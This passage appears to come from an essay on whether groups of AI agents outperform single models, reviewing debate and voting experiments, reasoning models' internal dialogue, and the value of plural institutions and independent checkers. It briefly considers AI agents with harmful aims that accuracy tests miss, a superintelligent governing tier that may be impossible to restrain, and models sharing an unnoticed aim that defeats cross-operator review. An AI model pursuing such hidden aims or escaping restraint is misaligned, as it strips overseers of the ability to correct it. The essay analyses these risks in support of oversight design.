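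| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote over 5 answers | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers | 1.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each agent's share of the facts favoured a wrong candidate, so more votes made the result worse. Debate did much better than the vote over 30 answers, which used about as many tokens, but worse than debate with irrelevant messages. The real messages mostly reinforced shared mistakes. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4% of the time after reading their real messages and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones.

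With the combined evidence, this model scored 92.5% using 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. The debate scored 74 points lower, which shows how badly the agents pooled what they knew. Better reasoners should close much of that gap, since an agent that understood the task would report every fact that only it had and ask the others for theirs. Agents with partial evidence might therefore gain more from a group as all its members became more capable, unlike agents whose only problem is careless reasoning.

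The experiment supports collecting evidence from many sources, but not having many minds judge it, because one copy with all the facts needed no help. But evidence can be hard to collect. People know things about their own lives that they can't fully describe, and they may hide what they know from an authority they distrust. Even a central mind that reasoned perfectly would lack that evidence.

### Many voices inside one model

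A single model might also be able to debate with itself. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models trained to reason at length do well partly because they simulate a discussion among different perspectives. If they are right, a reasoning model may already have some of the benefits of a group, much as a distilled network gains some of the benefits of an ensemble.

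One study compared written reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from models without reasoning training. Another language model labelled conversational behaviour in each text. After adjusting for length and for the problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than that of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. The labels also indicated more varied personalities and expertise in the reasoning models' texts.

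To check the labels, Kim, Lai and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of human debates. The labelling model assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. It can therefore separate people who really are different, but this doesn't show that a text by one author contains several perspectives, since the author may simply have asked a question and answered it.

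A second experiment tested for causation. In a small reasoning model, Kim, Lai and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

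The strengthened model also checked its work about six more times per problem. Surprise may therefore have helped by making the model reconsider its last step, which doesn't require imagining anyone else. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped much less. On average, it produced accuracy only about 4 points higher than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation.

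In a third experiment, they trained two small models with 3 billion parameters each. Conversational behaviour became more common even though they rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in the reward-based training.

These experiments are good evidence that questioning and doubting its own reasoning helps a model. They don't show that the internal voices make independent errors, which a group needs in order to correct its members' mistakes. Every voice comes from the same network and training data. Althoubi found that switching on reasoning made a model's wrong answers more alike, so a model can argue with itself and still reach the same wrong conclusion repeatedly. Internal debate may catch slips that other models would have caught, but it can't replace the contribution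 of a model with different knowledge.

### What accuracy scores leave out

Most of the experiments test groups of copies of one model, all with the same training and aims, on questions with known answers. Plural institutions, such as independent courts and a free press, raise the share of correct answers and also protect people from leaders with bad aims, keep power from concentrating, and expose failures that those in charge missed or hid.

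Better reasoning makes an agent more effective at pursuing its aims but doesn't improve the aims themselves. A copy of the agent could point out mistakes in a harmful plan, but it would share the plan's goal. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal bad aims, because an agent that has them can still answer exam questions correctly.

Good aims and flawless reasoning may not be enough for a good outcome either. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables for their users. Each makes extra bookings to be sure of getting a table, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system did its job perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that good outcomes depend on how agents adapt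 to each other, which tests of a single agent on a fixed task can't measure.

The example also shows that having many minds creates problems of its own, since a single planner could have allocated the tables without any false bookings. Trivedi and colleagues want many agents with institutions to coordinate them, partly because such arrangements last only while the people affected accept them. People who lose real say in decisions may resist or withdraw, even if the decisions are accurate.

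Greater accuracy may even concentrate power and make it harder to keep the institutions that could correct the most accurate mind. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a system in which a superintelligent level of government sits above less capable ones. The lower levels gradually lose their role as the top level clearly outperforms them on more and more problems. The paper contrasts a superintelligence, which might be impossible to restrain, with the dictators of ancient Rome, whose advantage over other citizens was limited and who still depended on society.

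Accuracy scores also hide rare failures. Suppose a model makes a million decisions and gets one in 10,000 wrong, making 100 errors. An independent checker that catches 90 of them would raise accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.999%, a gain too small for an ordinary test to detect. If even one of those 90 errors could do irreversible damage, the checker might be far more valuable than the gain in accuracy suggests.

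A checker can also lose its value without anyone noticing. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who work with an AI that reads scans. Junior radiologists learn from the AI's annotations and senior ones get out of practice, so they catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. If the AI then learns from the cases they approve, the two become more alike, and the radiologists' review adds less each year even though the hospital still gets two opinions on every scan.

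### Two readings of the shrinking gains

Some researchers take the evidence on capable models as a reason to rely less on groups. Tran and Kiela attribute many of the reported advantages of teams to extra computation and poor use of context. Kim, Gu and colleagues, who proposed the 45% threshold for agent teams, concluded that capable models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* takes a similar view of politics, criticising the theorist Hélène Landemore for using Hong and Page's work to defend democracy. If these claims extend to superintelligence, they weaken the argument that it needs equals to correct its errors. But they all concern how well groups solve problems, so anyone who uses them to argue for a single superintelligent authority must also assume that solving problems is the main purpose of having many minds.

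Others think the experiments have tested the wrong kind of group. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that current multi-agent systems lack much of the diversity that makes human research communities successful. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents may appear independent while sharing a model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. It proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before they see one another's. On this view, a failed debate among five copies of Llama doesn't test whether a diverse group would do better.

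The case against groups is strongest when all members have the same evidence and aims. They can then offer each other only the results of more thinking, which a very capable member could do alone. The case is much weaker when members have different knowledge or aims, and experiments with copies of one model provide little evidence about those situations.

Diversity within a group may also be hard to preserve. Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. If that continues, reviewers from different model families may correct fewer of each other's errors than their separate origins suggest. Using different operators could still help, since rival operators have reasons to expose each other's failures even when their models make similar mistakes. That protection would fail if the models shared an aim of their own that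 no operator had noticed.
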